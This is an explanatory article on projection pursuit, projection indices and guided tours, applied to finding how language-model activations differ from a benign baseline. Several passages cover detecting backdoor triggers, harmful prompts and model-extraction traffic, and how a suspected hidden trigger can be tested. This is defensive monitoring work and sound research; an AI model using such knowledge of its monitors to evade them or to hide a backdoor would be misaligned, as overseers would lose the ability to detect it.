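# Projection pursuit and guided tours for finding where model activations depart from a reference distribution

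## What does it mean for activations to depart from a baseline?

Projection pursuit is a statistical method for finding structure in data with many variables. A computer searches through flat, low-dimensional views of the data, scores each one, and keeps the view with the highest score. Jerome Friedman and John Tukey named the method in 1974. A tour animates the passage from one such view to the next, and a guided tour moves towards views with high scores. *Is This Normal?* (Calvi, Laa and Cook, 2025) extends the guided tour to data for which some normal condition is known. Its tour moves towards views in which a new sample lies furthest from a distribution that describes the normal condition.

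Their own examples were liver tests and summer weather, but the same problem arises inside neural networks. A researcher may have recorded a language model's internal states on inputs that seem harmless, and want to know whether its states on other inputs differ, and how. The other inputs might be harmful requests, or prompts with a hidden trigger that someone planted in training (a backdoor).

### Activations and how researchers collect them

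A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector of numbers and pass it through a series of layers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a typical one, Gaperon, which has 32 layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total of 4,096 numbers per token, called the residual stream. An activation is the value of that total for one token at one layer.

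The largest open models have wider streams. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 61 layers and a width of 7,168 for DeepSeek-AI's larger model, and the model card for Moonshot's *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers and the same width. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* also gives 93 layers for K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026. DeepSeek's design keeps four parallel copies of the stream, so the full state between two layers has 4 × 7,168 = 28,672 numbers. Anyone collecting activations from this model has to choose between the whole state and the 7,168 numbers that enter each layer.

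An activation is a point in a space of p dimensions, where p ranges from a few thousand to nearly thirty thousand. A set of n activations is a table with n rows and p columns. The researcher compares two such tables, a baseline from inputs assumed to be benign and a new sample. The two should differ only in their inputs, but it is easy to introduce other differences by mistake.

The activations and the baseline must come from the same layer. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) reports the average length of the activation vector at five layers of three models. From the first of these layers to the last, it grew by a factor of 3.1 in GPT-J, 3.7 in Pythia and 8.8 in Llama, so activations from an early layer and a late one would be far apart even on identical text. Software can also introduce a mismatch. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*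 (2026) notes that for two common model families, the HuggingFace library returns the raw residual stream at every layer except the last, where it returns a normalised version.

The token position matters too. Many studies take the last token of the prompt because each position in these models draws only on itself and earlier ones, so only the last has access to the whole input. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* averages over the last eight prompt tokens instead. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) use activations of individual tokens throughout a text. This yields many more points, but neighbouring tokens depend on one another, and most statistical tests assume independent points.

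In its language-model experiments, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) looks for backdoors using final-token activations from 8 layers of a 26-layer model. The standard detectors in the comparison had 313 trusted inputs and 4,096 more for fitting. The test set held 313 clean inputs and 313 with the backdoor trigger.

The choice of benign inputs also determines what counts as normal. In one liver example from Calvi and colleagues, which uses simulated data that mimic a real consulting project, every patient in the new sample lay away from the centre of the normal range. The departure was real, but the patients were all women, and laboratories had traditionally computed normal values from healthy young men. Long German questions would likewise depart from a baseline of short English ones.

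### The statistical terms, on four points

A baseline of four activations in two dimensions is enough to show most of the terms. The activations are (5, 4), (−1, −2), (3, 0) and (1, 2), and their mean, the average in each coordinate, is μ = (2, 1).

A direction is a vector of length 1. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. For example, projecting the point (5, 4) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8) gives 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.2. Projecting onto two perpendicular directions gives two numbers, which a researcher can plot as a point.

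The variance of a coordinate is its average squared deviation from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. The first coordinate deviates by 3, −3, 1 and −1, so its variance is 5 and its standard deviation is about 2.2. The covariance of two coordinates is the average product of their deviations, here (9 + 9 − 1 − 1)/4 = 4. It is positive because the two tend to rise and fall together. The covariance matrix Σ has the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, so in the example its rows are (5, 4) and (4, 5). For activations with 4,096 coordinates, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries.

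Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction in which they vary most, and so on. In the example, the first principal component is the rising diagonal, roughly (0.71, 0.71), with variance 9. The second is the falling diagonal, roughly (0.71, −0.71), with variance 1.

In one dimension, a Gaussian distribution is a bell curve, with about 68% of its values within one standard deviation of the mean, 95% within two and 99.7% within three. In p dimensions, μ and Σ determine it completely, every projection of it is also Gaussian, and its surfaces of equal density are ellipsoids. The Gaussian with the μ and Σ of the four points has elliptical contours three times as long as they are wide.

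Whitening removes that elongation. It rotates the data onto the principal components and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation, here 3 and 1. Afterwards the baseline has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations. The Mahalanobis distance of a point x from the baseline mean is its ordinary distance after whitening:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Two new activations, A = (5, 4) and B = (5, −2), both lie at an ordinary distance of 4.2 from the mean. The Mahalanobis distance is only 1.4 for A, because A lies along the direction in which the baseline varies a lot, and 4.2 for B. Each coordinate of B is only 1.3 standard deviations from its mean, but the combination is unusual because one coordinate is high and the other low, while in the baseline they mostly move together. *Trust The Typical* (2026) shows the effect on real data. After a model turned 10,000 safe and 2,000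 toxic texts into vectors, Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups far better than ordinary distance did.

B also shows how principal component analysis can miss a departure. B's projection onto the first principal component, the direction with the most variance, falls exactly on the baseline mean, so a plot of that component would hide it. In language models, according to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the most telling anomalies in the change of activation from one layer to the next appear where clean inputs produce little variation. That paper's per-layer score divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and leaves out correlations, which takes less computation but would give A and B the same distance of 1.9. The detector in *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) does use the first principal component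 of safe prompts, but its score depends on the angle between a new activation and that component.

Excess kurtosis describes the tails of a distribution along one direction. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, measured in standard deviations, minus 3, which is the value for a Gaussian. If ninety of a hundred numbers are 0, five are 1 and five are −1, their excess kurtosis is 7, because the rare large values dominate the average. Numbers split evenly between 1 and −1 have an excess kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value.

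### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The simplest check uses no baseline. A researcher takes one sample and tests whether it looks non-Gaussian, for instance by searching for a direction with large excess kurtosis. Much of classical projection pursuit works this way, since clusters and outliers tend to make a distribution non-Gaussian. When the question is whether activations have departed from a benign baseline, this check can give both false positives and false negatives. If the baseline and the new sample both contain English and French prompts, which form two clusters, the new sample is strongly non-Gaussian even though nothing has changed. The check would also miss a new sample that is perfectly Gaussian but lies five standard deviations from the baseline.

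A researcher can also fit a Gaussian to the baseline and measure how well the new sample agrees with it. Calvi and colleagues take this approach, with an index that sums squared Mahalanobis distances in the projected view. Work on language models commonly does the same, usually without searching for a view. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) includes a comparison method that scores each activation by its Mahalanobis distance from the mean of safe samples, but takes the covariance from the full training pool. If the pool contains unsafe samples that spread in some direction, the fitted ellipsoid widens in that direction and departures along it count for less.

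The remaining option is to compare the two samples directly, without assuming a particular shape for either. The null hypothesis is that both come from the same distribution. Zakharov and colleagues pool the two samples, find the nearest neighbours of each baseline point, and count how many of those neighbours are also baseline points. With 100 points in each sample and one neighbour per point, the expected count is about 50 if the distributions are equal and rises to 100 if the samples are completely separate. They proved that, given enough data, the test detects any fixed difference between the two distributions. Another common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity of points within each sample with the average similarity between samples. *Hopscotch* (2025) applied it to the activations of a Llama model before and after removing some attention blocks,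 the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. At layer 19 the discrepancy was 0.26, and rescaling the remaining parts reduced it to 0.11.

Only the two-sample comparison directly tests whether new activations depart from a benign baseline. The Gaussian comparison does so to the extent that the baseline is Gaussian; where it is not, fresh benign activations can also fit the reference badly. The Gaussian comparison is practical because it needs only μ and Σ at the time of use, scores single activations as they arrive, and has a simple geometry that can be drawn. To guard against mistaking a poor Gaussian fit for a departure from the baseline, researchers can score held-out benign activations in the same way and compare the new sample with those, which is also a two-sample comparison.

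### The forms a departure can take

The simplest departure is a shift in the mean. Suppose the baseline along one direction is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and every new activation moves by half a standard deviation. Hardly any of them looks unusual alone, but the average of 400 independent activations has a standard error of 0.05, so the average shifts by ten standard errors. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) makes this point about people who query a model to train a copy of it. Each query is plausible, so the detector has to compare a whole window of traffic with a benign reference.

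The spread can change while the mean stays the same. A wider spread puts more activations far from the centre, where a threshold on Mahalanobis distance will flag some of them. If the spread narrows instead, so that the standard deviation falls to 0.3, practically every new activation is well inside the normal range and the threshold flags none, although the two distributions are plainly different. Zakharov and colleagues include both shifts of the mean and changes of scale in their synthetic tests, in up to 2,500 dimensions.

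The shape of a distribution can change while its mean and variance stay the same. If half of the new activations sit at 1 and half at −1, the mean is still 0 and the variance is still 1. A method that uses only the mean and covariance of the new sample cannot detect this change, but excess kurtosis drops from 0 to −2.

Finally, a small subgroup may move while the rest of the activations stay in place, as when a few prompts with a backdoor trigger arrive among ordinary traffic. If 1% of the activations move by five standard deviations, the overall mean shifts by only 0.05 standard deviations and the variance rises by about a quarter, but the excess kurtosis rises to about 3.7. Detection depends a good deal on the subgroup's size, which is why Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) varied the fraction of affected data in *Failing Loudly*. Several subgroups may also move in different directions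 at once. Calvi and colleagues suggest splitting such points into groups and searching for a view of each, because a single view averages over the groups and may not show any of them well.

### Why the direction matters

Knowing only that activations have shifted gives a researcher little to work with. Besides detecting a shift, Rabanser and colleagues also looked for the examples most typical of it and judged whether it does harm. Knowing the direction of the shift helps with both. In the liver data, the axes of the final view showed that one enzyme had gone up in an ageing patient and another had gone down. The coordinates of an activation have no such names, so the researcher has to sort the inputs along the direction and read those at the far end. If they are all in German, the shift was in language. If they share an odd phrase that appears in none of the benign prompts, the phrase may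 be a hidden trigger, and the researcher can test it by adding it to new prompts and projecting their activations onto the same direction.

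## How does projection pursuit score and find a direction?

In two dimensions, a researcher can find the most revealing direction by turning the line of projection one degree at a time and looking at all 180 views. One-degree steps are small enough because neighbouring views look much the same. In ten dimensions, a direction takes nine angles to specify, and trying only ten values of each would give a billion views, too many to inspect. Projection pursuit therefore guides the search with a formula called the projection index, which scores how interesting a projection is.

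Principal component analysis is a form of projection pursuit that uses variance as the index. Jones and Sibson (1987), in *What is Projection Pursuit?*, called it "something of a blunt instrument", because the directions of greatest variance may not show any structure.

### Why the Gaussian counts as uninteresting

Joseph Kruskal proposed in 1969 that a computer could look for clusters by maximising an "index of condensation". Friedman and Tukey's *A Projection Pursuit Algorithm for Exploratory Data Analysis* (1974) built on his work. Friedman and Tukey had noticed that people who rotated data on an interactive display tended to look for views where many points lay very close together while the data as a whole stayed spread out. In their first problem, from particle physics, the points lay near three rods, and Tukey later recalled that they wanted views where one rod collapsed into a compact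 pile.

The paper attracted little attention at first. In the 1980s, Huber (1985), in *Projection Pursuit*, and Jones and Sibson independently gave the method a theory by reversing its approach. Both first defined an uninteresting view as one where the data look Gaussian, then searched for the views that look least Gaussian.

One reason is that a mean and a covariance matrix describe a Gaussian completely, and principal component analysis already displays both. After whitening, a Gaussian cloud looks the same from every direction, so no view can reveal more structure. Jones and Sibson also argued from entropy, which measures how spread out and unpredictable a distribution is. Among all distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy and in that sense the least structure. Huber's reason was that most low-dimensional views of a high-dimensional cloud are close to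 Gaussian, which Persi Diaconis and David Freedman had proved in 1984 under certain conditions. A clearly non-Gaussian view is therefore unusual and worth examining.

In the discussion printed with Jones and Sibson's paper, John Gower remarked that a uniform distribution, like a Gaussian, is pretty uninteresting, and perhaps so is any distribution with a single peak. Tukey doubted that methods built around Gaussian clouds would suit most real data, and gave particle physics as an example where they fail. Jones and Sibson conceded that other reference shapes were possible, but expected the results to be broadly similar. The choice of reference shape matters more for activations, because the baseline may be far from Gaussian.

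### What the main indices measure

Suppose the data are already white, and let z₁, …, zₙ be their coordinates along one direction, with mean 0, variance 1 and density f. Friedman and Tukey's index multiplies the spread of these values by their local density:

I = s × d, where d = Σᵢ Σⱼ g(|zᵢ − zⱼ|)

The spread s is similar to a standard deviation but somewhat less sensitive to outliers. The function g is large for close pairs and zero for pairs further apart than a chosen width h. One option is g(r) = h − r for distances r up to h. With h = 0.5, four points at −1, −1, 1 and 1 include two coinciding pairs. Each contributes 0.5, so d is 1 if each pair counts once. Four evenly spaced points with the same variance have neighbors 0.89 apart, which is more than h, so d is 0.

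Jones and Sibson showed that d estimates the integral of f², which is smallest when f is a parabola. They concluded that the index measures any departure from a parabola, not just clustering. Tukey rejected this reading of the original procedure. Francis Marriott pointed out that Friedman and Tukey had used a much narrower width, intended to find dense spots without smoothing the whole distribution.

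Replacing f² with f log f makes the Gaussian the shape with the lowest score. Negative entropy, or negentropy, is the gap between the entropy of a Gaussian with the same variance and the entropy of the data:

J = ½ log(2πe) + ∫ f(z) log f(z) dz

Negentropy is 0 for a Gaussian and positive for any other distribution, so in principle it responds to any departure from a Gaussian shape. A uniform distribution scores 0.18, and two equal clusters centred at ±0.98 with standard deviation 0.2 score 0.92. Computing negentropy requires an estimate of f for every direction the computer tries. Scrucca and Serafini (2019), in *Projection pursuit based on Gaussian mixtures and evolutionary algorithms*, avoid the repeated estimation by fitting a mixture of Gaussians once, in the full space. Any projection of a Gaussian mixture is another Gaussian mixture, whose means and covariances can be computed by matrix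 multiplication. The entropy of a mixture has no exact formula, so Scrucca and Serafini approximate it.

Moment indices are cheaper still. Jones and Sibson's version for one direction is

M = (κ₃² + κ₄²/4) / 12

where κ₃ is the skewness, the average cubed deviation in standard deviations, and κ₄ is the excess kurtosis. It approximates negentropy for shapes close to a Gaussian. The computer can calculate all the third and fourth moments of the data once and get the score of any direction from them. That takes 935 numbers for 10 variables, but about 12 trillion for activations with 4,096 coordinates, so there it is better to project the data afresh each time.

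The holes index scores views with few points near the centre:

H = (1 − (1/n) Σ exp(−zᵢ²/2)) / (1 − exp(−1/2))

The exponential is close to 1 for points near the centre and close to 0 for distant ones. The central mass index is 1 − H, which is high when most points cluster near the centre and a few are far from it. For a two-dimensional view, the squared distance from the centre replaces zᵢ² and exp(−1) replaces exp(−1/2).

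The Wasserstein distance is the cost of rearranging the data into a Gaussian. In one dimension, a computer sorts the points, pairs each with the corresponding quantile qᵢ of a standard Gaussian, and averages the squared gaps:

W² = (1/n) Σ (z₍ᵢ₎ − qᵢ)²

W also measures a simple shift. If the new sample has the same shape as the Gaussian but its mean is one standard deviation away, W is 1.

The table gives the scores of four shapes, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Each cluster is a single point, so the differences are larger than in real data.

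| Shape | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Moment index M | Holes H | Wasserstein W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Two clusters, 50:50 | 0 | −2 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Three evenly spaced clusters, 1:4:1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Two clusters, 99:1 | 9.8 | 95 | 196 | 0.04 | 1.21 |

Marriott devised the 1:4:1 case as an objection to moment indices, because it has three clearly separate clusters but a moment index of exactly 0. Jones and Sibson replied that such cases show the limits of the index but do not undermine its basis. In the last row, which shows a more common problem, one outlying point in a hundred gives a moment index more than two thousand times that of two equal clusters. A search with this index will therefore often end at outliers. In many dimensions, it may end at points that look like outliers only because the search chose a direction pointing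 straight at them.

Linear discriminant indices differ from the others in using labels. If W is the variation within groups, B the variation between group means, and the columns of A are the directions of the view, the index is

L = 1 − |AᵀWA| / |Aᵀ(W + B)A|

where the bars denote determinants. For a single direction, L is the share of the total variance that lies between the groups. A researcher could label the baseline as one group and the new sample as the other. Two groups of equal size, each with standard deviation 1 and with means 2 apart, give L = 0.5. If the means coincide, L is 0 however much the spread or shape has changed. A penalised version, by Eun-Kyung Lee and Dianne Cook (2010), is for data with many correlated variables, where estimates of W become unreliable.

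### Why low kurtosis finds clusters and high kurtosis finds outliers

A search for low kurtosis and a search for high kurtosis lead to different structures, and a calculation with two clusters explains why. Put a fraction q of the points at 1 and the rest at 0. The mean is q and the variance is v = q(1 − q). The average fourth power of the deviations works out as v(1 − 3v). Dividing by v² and subtracting 3 gives

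excess kurtosis = 1/v − 6

The variance v is largest when the clusters are equal, which gives the minimum of −2. Every point then lies exactly one standard deviation from the mean, so no large deviations raise the average fourth power. With a 99:1 split, the few points in the small cluster hardly affect the standard deviation and end up about ten standard deviations from the mean. Their fourth power is about 10,000, which dominates the average even at a weight of 1%.

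Real clusters have some width. Two equally sized clusters with standard deviation 1 and centres 5 apart have an excess kurtosis of −1.5, compared with the 3.7 given earlier for a subgroup of 1%. A search for low kurtosis therefore suits a sample in which about half the activations have moved, and a search for high kurtosis suits one with a few backdoored prompts. At a split of about 21:79, the excess kurtosis is 0 and neither search finds anything. Skewness would still reveal this split, with a value of 1.4 if the clusters are very tight.

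### The search, step by step

The search begins with centring and whitening. Classical projection pursuit does this with the mean and covariance of the sample under study, which erases any difference in mean or covariance between that sample and a baseline. That difference may be what a researcher wants to find. To keep it, the researcher has to whiten the sample with the baseline's mean and covariance instead. The anomaly index of Calvi and colleagues likewise measures distances from the baseline.

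Gower warned that whitening enlarges distances in directions where the data hardly varied, so noise in those directions can hide clusters. Instead of whitening, Scrucca and Serafini only centre the data and, if the variables have different units, rescale each one. When there are many variables, Jones and Sibson suggest keeping only the larger principal components. For activations, this might discard evidence of a departure from the reference distribution, because that evidence can lie in the smaller components.

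The computer then starts from a principal component or a random direction. It takes a small step in whichever way raises the index fastest, then rescales the new direction to length 1. For a two-dimensional view, it also keeps the two directions perpendicular. It repeats this until no step raises the index. The final direction doesn't need to be very precise, because the view changes only gradually with the direction.

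The search can stop at a local maximum rather than the highest value of the index, so the computer repeats it from other starting directions. In projection pursuit, these local maxima are often useful because they may show different structures. Jones and Sibson's example uses six measurements on each of 74 flea beetles from three species, without giving the computer the species labels. They used an entropy index, on which a Gaussian sample smoothed in the same way would score about −1.50. Starting from the first principal component raised the index from −1.44 to −1.35 and separated one species. Starting from the second raised it from −1.49 to −1.32 and separated another. Starting from the third raised it from −1.48 to −1.41 and separated the remaining species less well.

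A single direction that separates all three species exists, but it scored only −1.43 and was not near a peak. Two tight clusters with sizes in the ratio 2:1 have an excess kurtosis of −1.5, the same as three equal and evenly spaced clusters, but the two-cluster distribution is also skewed. A direction that splits one species from the other two therefore looks less Gaussian than one that separates all three. A two-dimensional search, starting from the first two principal components, raised the moment index from 0.90 to 2.53 and did show three clear clusters. This view closely matched the one that a discriminant method found using the labels.

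Friedman had less success with restarts. In the discussion of Jones and Sibson's paper, he reported that random variation in the sample creates a very large number of small peaks, which trap a simple climb unless it starts near a substantial one. Jones and Sibson preferred to smooth the data more so that fewer small peaks arise. But too much smoothing also removes real structure, and neither side offered a rule that works for all data.

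After finding a direction, the computer can remove the structure found there and search again. Friedman's 1987 algorithm reshapes the data along that direction until they look Gaussian, and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. *Projection Pursuit Methods for Data Analysis* (Friedman and Stuetzle, 1981) describes a more general loop. It starts with a model of the data, finds a projection in which the data deviate from the model, updates the model to include what that projection shows, and repeats until no projection shows a deviation. A reference distribution fitted to benign activations could serve as the first model. Each round would then add to the model one more way the new sample differs from the reference.

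A simpler option is to require each new direction to be perpendicular to the earlier ones. Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar (2023), in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals*, analysed this procedure with the Wasserstein index. They assumed that the data are non-Gaussian in a few directions and independent and nearly Gaussian in the rest. If the number of dimensions is a small enough fraction of the number of points, the directions with the highest index lie mostly in the non-Gaussian part. Each direction's component outside that part has length at most 2/SNR, where the signal-to-noise ratio SNR measures how clearly the two parts differ. The proof assumes that the search finds the true maximum, but the index has many peaks, and they left an efficient way of finding the highest one to future work.

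### How the software searches

The R package tourr, the standard software for guided tours, offers several search methods. *Visual Diagnostics for Constrained Optimisation with Application to Guided Tours* (Zhang, Cook and colleagues, 2021) compares three of them. Creeping random search mixes the current view with a random one and moves only if the index rises. It narrows the neighbourhood over time and stops after a set number of failed tries. Simulated annealing samples in the same way but sometimes accepts a worse view, so it can leave a minor peak. It does so with probability exp(−Δ/T), where Δ is the drop in the index and T is a "temperature" that falls over time. Pseudo-derivative search tests views very close to the current one, picks the most promising direction of change, and then looks for the best view along it.

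On a smooth index with five variables, creeping random search and pseudo-derivative search both reached the peak. The random search was faster, but the pseudo-derivative search ended closer to the peak. On a noisy index, the pseudo-derivative search barely moved from its starting point, because small differences between neighbouring views were a poor guide to where the peak was. Creeping random search and simulated annealing both came close to the best value. When the index had a second, lower peak, simulated annealing with a wide neighbourhood found the higher one from 16 of 20 starts. The package also has a polishing step that makes many small random changes around the final view, which in one example gave four clusters much cleaner edges.

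A search also depends on how close it must get to a good view before the index rises, an angle Tukey called the squint angle. Suppose only one direction of whitened data is non-Gaussian, with excess kurtosis K, and the other directions are independent of it. At an angle θ from that direction, the excess kurtosis is K cos⁴θ, which falls to a quarter of K at 45° and a sixteenth at 60°. A typical random direction has about 1% of the full value in ten dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions it has about one part in 17 million, so a climb from a random start has almost no slope to follow.

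Zhang, Cook and colleagues (2025), in *Squintability and Other Metrics for Assessing Projection Pursuit Indexes*, turned this idea into a number. Squintability is the share of the total rise in the index that a search has gained by the time it has halved its distance to the best view:

ς = (g(r₀/2) − g(r₀)) / (g(0) − g(r₀))

Here g(r) is the index at distance r from the best view, and r₀ is the starting distance. A straight-line rise gives 0.5, and an index that rises only at the end gives a value near 0. In the example above, the size of the excess kurtosis has a squintability ς of 0.56 when the search starts at a right angle to the non-Gaussian direction. Zhang and colleagues estimated squintability by moving in small steps from each of 50 random views to the best one. They also measured smoothness, by fitting a statistical model to the index at 500 random views. For a sine wave hidden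 among noise variables, with four variables in all, squintability was 0.57 for an index based on smooth curves and 0.08 for one based on the thinness of the cloud of points.

The main experiment used a newer method, jellyfish search, in which a swarm of candidate views moves partly at random and partly towards the best view so far. The target was a pipe or a sine wave in data with 4 to 12 dimensions. The experiment ran the search 50 times for each of 77 combinations of data, index and settings. A run counted as a success if its final index value was within 0.05 of the best value from the 50 runs.

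Each one-place rise in the squintability ranking multiplied the odds of success by 1.23 (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.38), and each added dimension multiplied them by 0.58 (0.45 to 0.73). Ten more jellyfish multiplied the odds by 1.32. Smoothness had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 0.92 to 1.11). That is plausible for a random search, which does not use slopes, but it would not hold for the pseudo-derivative search that failed on a noisy index. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the 77 combinations came from only 23 distinct pairs of index and data.

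In a separate comparison on the pipe data with 6 to 12 dimensions, jellyfish search found the shape more consistently than creeping random search, though both did worse as dimensions were added. Its 100 jellyfish made up to 100 moves each, for up to about 10,000 evaluations of the index. Activations have hundreds of times as many dimensions as the largest of these tests.

### The link with independent component analysis

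Independent component analysis assumes that the data are linear mixtures of independent hidden sources and tries to recover them. One family of methods looks for directions that are as independent of one another as possible. Another looks for the least Gaussian directions, because a mixture of independent sources is usually closer to a Gaussian than the sources themselves. After whitening, the second approach is projection pursuit with kurtosis or negentropy as the index. Projection pursuit does not require independent sources, but without that assumption, a direction with a high index gives an unusual view of the data and may not correspond to a separate cause.

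## How do tours move through projections, and what have they shown in neural networks?

A projection pursuit search ends with a still picture of the best view it found. The picture doesn't show how the data look from nearby angles or how this view relates to others. A tour shows both by turning the data smoothly from view to view while a person watches. Asimov and Buja (1994), in *The Grand Tour via Geodesic Interpolation of 2-frames*, compare it to walking around an abstract sculpture in a museum.

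### How a tour gets from one view to the next

A two-dimensional view of p-dimensional data needs two directions, one for the horizontal axis of the screen and one for the vertical. These directions are the columns of a p × 2 matrix A. They are perpendicular and have length 1, so they form an orthonormal basis of the viewing plane. If X is the n × p table of centred data, the n × 2 table XA gives the coordinates of the plotted points.

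To move from a starting view A₀ to a target view A₁, the computer first finds the two principal angles between their planes. The first is the smallest angle between any line in one plane and any line in the other. The second is the angle between the lines perpendicular to those two, each within its own plane. The cosines of the angles are the singular values of the 2 × 2 matrix A₀ᵀA₁. In three dimensions, two planes through the origin always share a line, so the first angle is 0 and the tour only has to rotate the viewing plane about that line. In four or more dimensions, both angles can be as large as 90°.

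The tour then turns each line steadily towards its partner. If a and b are unit vectors along a matching pair of lines, an angle θ apart, the direction after a fraction t of the journey is

u(t) = cos(tθ) a + sin(tθ) c, where c = (b − a cos θ) / sin θ

Suppose the data have four coordinates, the starting view plots the first against the second, and the target plots the third against the fourth. Both principal angles are 90°. Halfway through, the horizontal direction is (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0) and the vertical one is (0, 0.71, 0, 0.71). They have length 1 and are perpendicular, so this frame is a true projection of the data, as is every other frame along the path. Averaging the starting and target matrices instead would give a horizontal direction of (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), which has length 0.71. The picture would shrink by 29% and then grow back, and a viewer might mistake that for a feature of the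 data.

Two planes together span at most four dimensions, so each leg of a tour involves no more than four, even if the activations have 7,168. Asimov and Buja note that the route described above is the shortest one between the planes, but that it doesn't control how the final picture is rotated on the screen, so viewers may not recognise a view when it returns. Asimov and Buja therefore also worked out the shortest route between two specific pairs of axes.

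### Random and guided routes

Asimov (1983), in *The Grand Tour*, defined a grand tour as a sequence of planes that comes arbitrarily close to every possible plane if it runs long enough. One of his methods rotates the data within every pair of coordinate axes at once, at speeds chosen so that the combined motion never repeats. For data with p variables, this takes p(p − 1)/2 rotations per frame, and he showed how to reduce that to 2p − 3. The method visits some regions of the space of planes more than others.

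Choosing targets at random avoids that bias and is simpler. The computer draws two lists of p random Gaussian numbers and makes them perpendicular and of length 1. The tour moves to the plane they define, and the computer draws again. The tour then spends equal time in regions of equal size in the space of planes, so the viewer sees a representative sample of views of the data.

Asimov also estimated that to pass within 10° of every possible plane, a tour must visit at least 66 planes in three dimensions, 3,258 in four and 143,529 in five. At one plane a second, the tour in five dimensions would take about 40 hours. In thousands of dimensions, a random view shows almost nothing of a single unusual direction.

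The guided tour of Cook, Buja and colleagues (1995), in *Grand Tour and Projection Pursuit*, replaces the random target with a better one. If I is the projection index, the new target is

A₁ = orth(A₀ + k ∂I/∂A)

where k sets how far to go and orth makes the columns perpendicular and of length 1 again. Each target is one uphill step of an ordinary projection pursuit search, and the tour animates the passage to it. At a peak the tour would stand still, so it goes back to random targets for a while and then resumes climbing from wherever it has got to. This amounts to projection pursuit with many random starts, except that the viewer sees the whole search and can decide when a climb should begin.

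Their program, XGobi, plotted the index over time in a second window and kept a small picture of each peak, which the viewer could click to return to that view. It could also link two windows, so that the search ran on whitened data while the viewer also saw the same view in the original coordinates. This helped with shapes such as a short, wide tube. Points on its surface show an obvious hole, but whitening stretches the tube and makes the hole harder to see. The viewer could also put half of a data set in each window to check whether a view that was interesting in one half was interesting in the other.

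### What motion shows that a still picture does not

Projection never lengthens a distance, so points that are close together in the full space stay close in every frame, and a gap on the screen is at least as wide in the data. Overlap on the screen is much weaker evidence that two groups are close, because one may lie behind the other. Such groups separate on the screen as the view turns.

Cook and colleagues tried the guided tour on the particle physics data that Friedman and Tukey had used in 1974, which has 500 observations of seven variables. The first two principal components suggested perhaps three clusters. Friedman and Tukey's index had led to a Z-shaped view, and a later index had led to a triangle. With the guided tour, Cook and colleagues could describe the whole shape, a flat triangle with two thin arms extending from each corner.

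They reached this description in stages. A tour guided by the holes index stopped at a local peak that showed the triangle and two of the arms. They marked these with different symbols. The index's highest peak was not very informative. A tour guided by the central mass index then revealed more arms and three outlying points. Finally, they switched the guidance off and watched the marked points move in a grand tour to find out which arms met at which corner.

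They also used the motion to work out how many dimensions each part had. A single two-dimensional view of seven-dimensional data hides five dimensions, so something that looks like a line may be a sheet seen edge on. A true line looks like a line or a point in every view. The arms looked like lines or points in most of the views, and the central part always looked like a triangle, a line or a point.

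### Steering by hand

In a manual tour, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, the viewer gradually moves one variable into or out of the view. If two clusters merge as a variable's contribution falls to zero, the separation depended on that variable. *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours* (2022) recommends manual control for this kind of sensitivity check and extends manual control to slice tours, which show only the points near the viewing plane.

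Controlling single variables is less useful for activations, because the coordinates have no names and a direction spread evenly over 4,096 of them gives each a weight of only 0.016. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) instead describes a program that lets the viewer select a group of points and drag it across the screen, and adjusts the projection to match. A researcher could use this to pull a handful of odd activations away from the baseline and see which other points move with them.

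### A grand tour of small image classifiers

Li, Zhao and Scheidegger (2020) made the most detailed use of tours on neural networks in *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour*. They trained small networks to classify images from three datasets, each with ten classes: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Each network's last layer, softmax, turns ten raw scores into ten probabilities that add up to 1. The researchers trained each network for 99 epochs, or passes through the training images, and recorded activations throughout.

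Their main views show the softmax layer, so p is only 10, and each axis gives the network's confidence in one class. An image sits at a class's corner when the network gives that class full confidence, and between corners when the confidence is split among classes. Before training, all the images lie near the centre. Principal component analysis does little to help choose a view, because the classes are equally large and the data vary about as much towards one corner as towards another.

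On the digits, the training loss, which measures the network's errors, almost stopped falling around epochs 14 and 21 and then dropped again. The network had learned most digits early, but it began to recognise 1s only at epoch 14 and 7s only at epoch 21. A suitable linear view shows the 1s and later the 7s moving to their corners. A plot of the loss for each digit shows the same events clearly, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, but someone must first think to split the loss by digit.

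They also toured training and test images side by side. On MNIST, both sets moved straight to the correct corners and had settled after about 50 epochs. On CIFAR-10, most training images reached their corners while test images kept moving back and forth, and the two clouds still looked clearly different at epoch 99. The network had overfitted, learning details of the training images that did not carry over to new ones. This is a two-sample comparison judged by eye, with the training images as the baseline and the test images as the new sample. Test accuracy would also have revealed the overfitting, but not how individual images moved.

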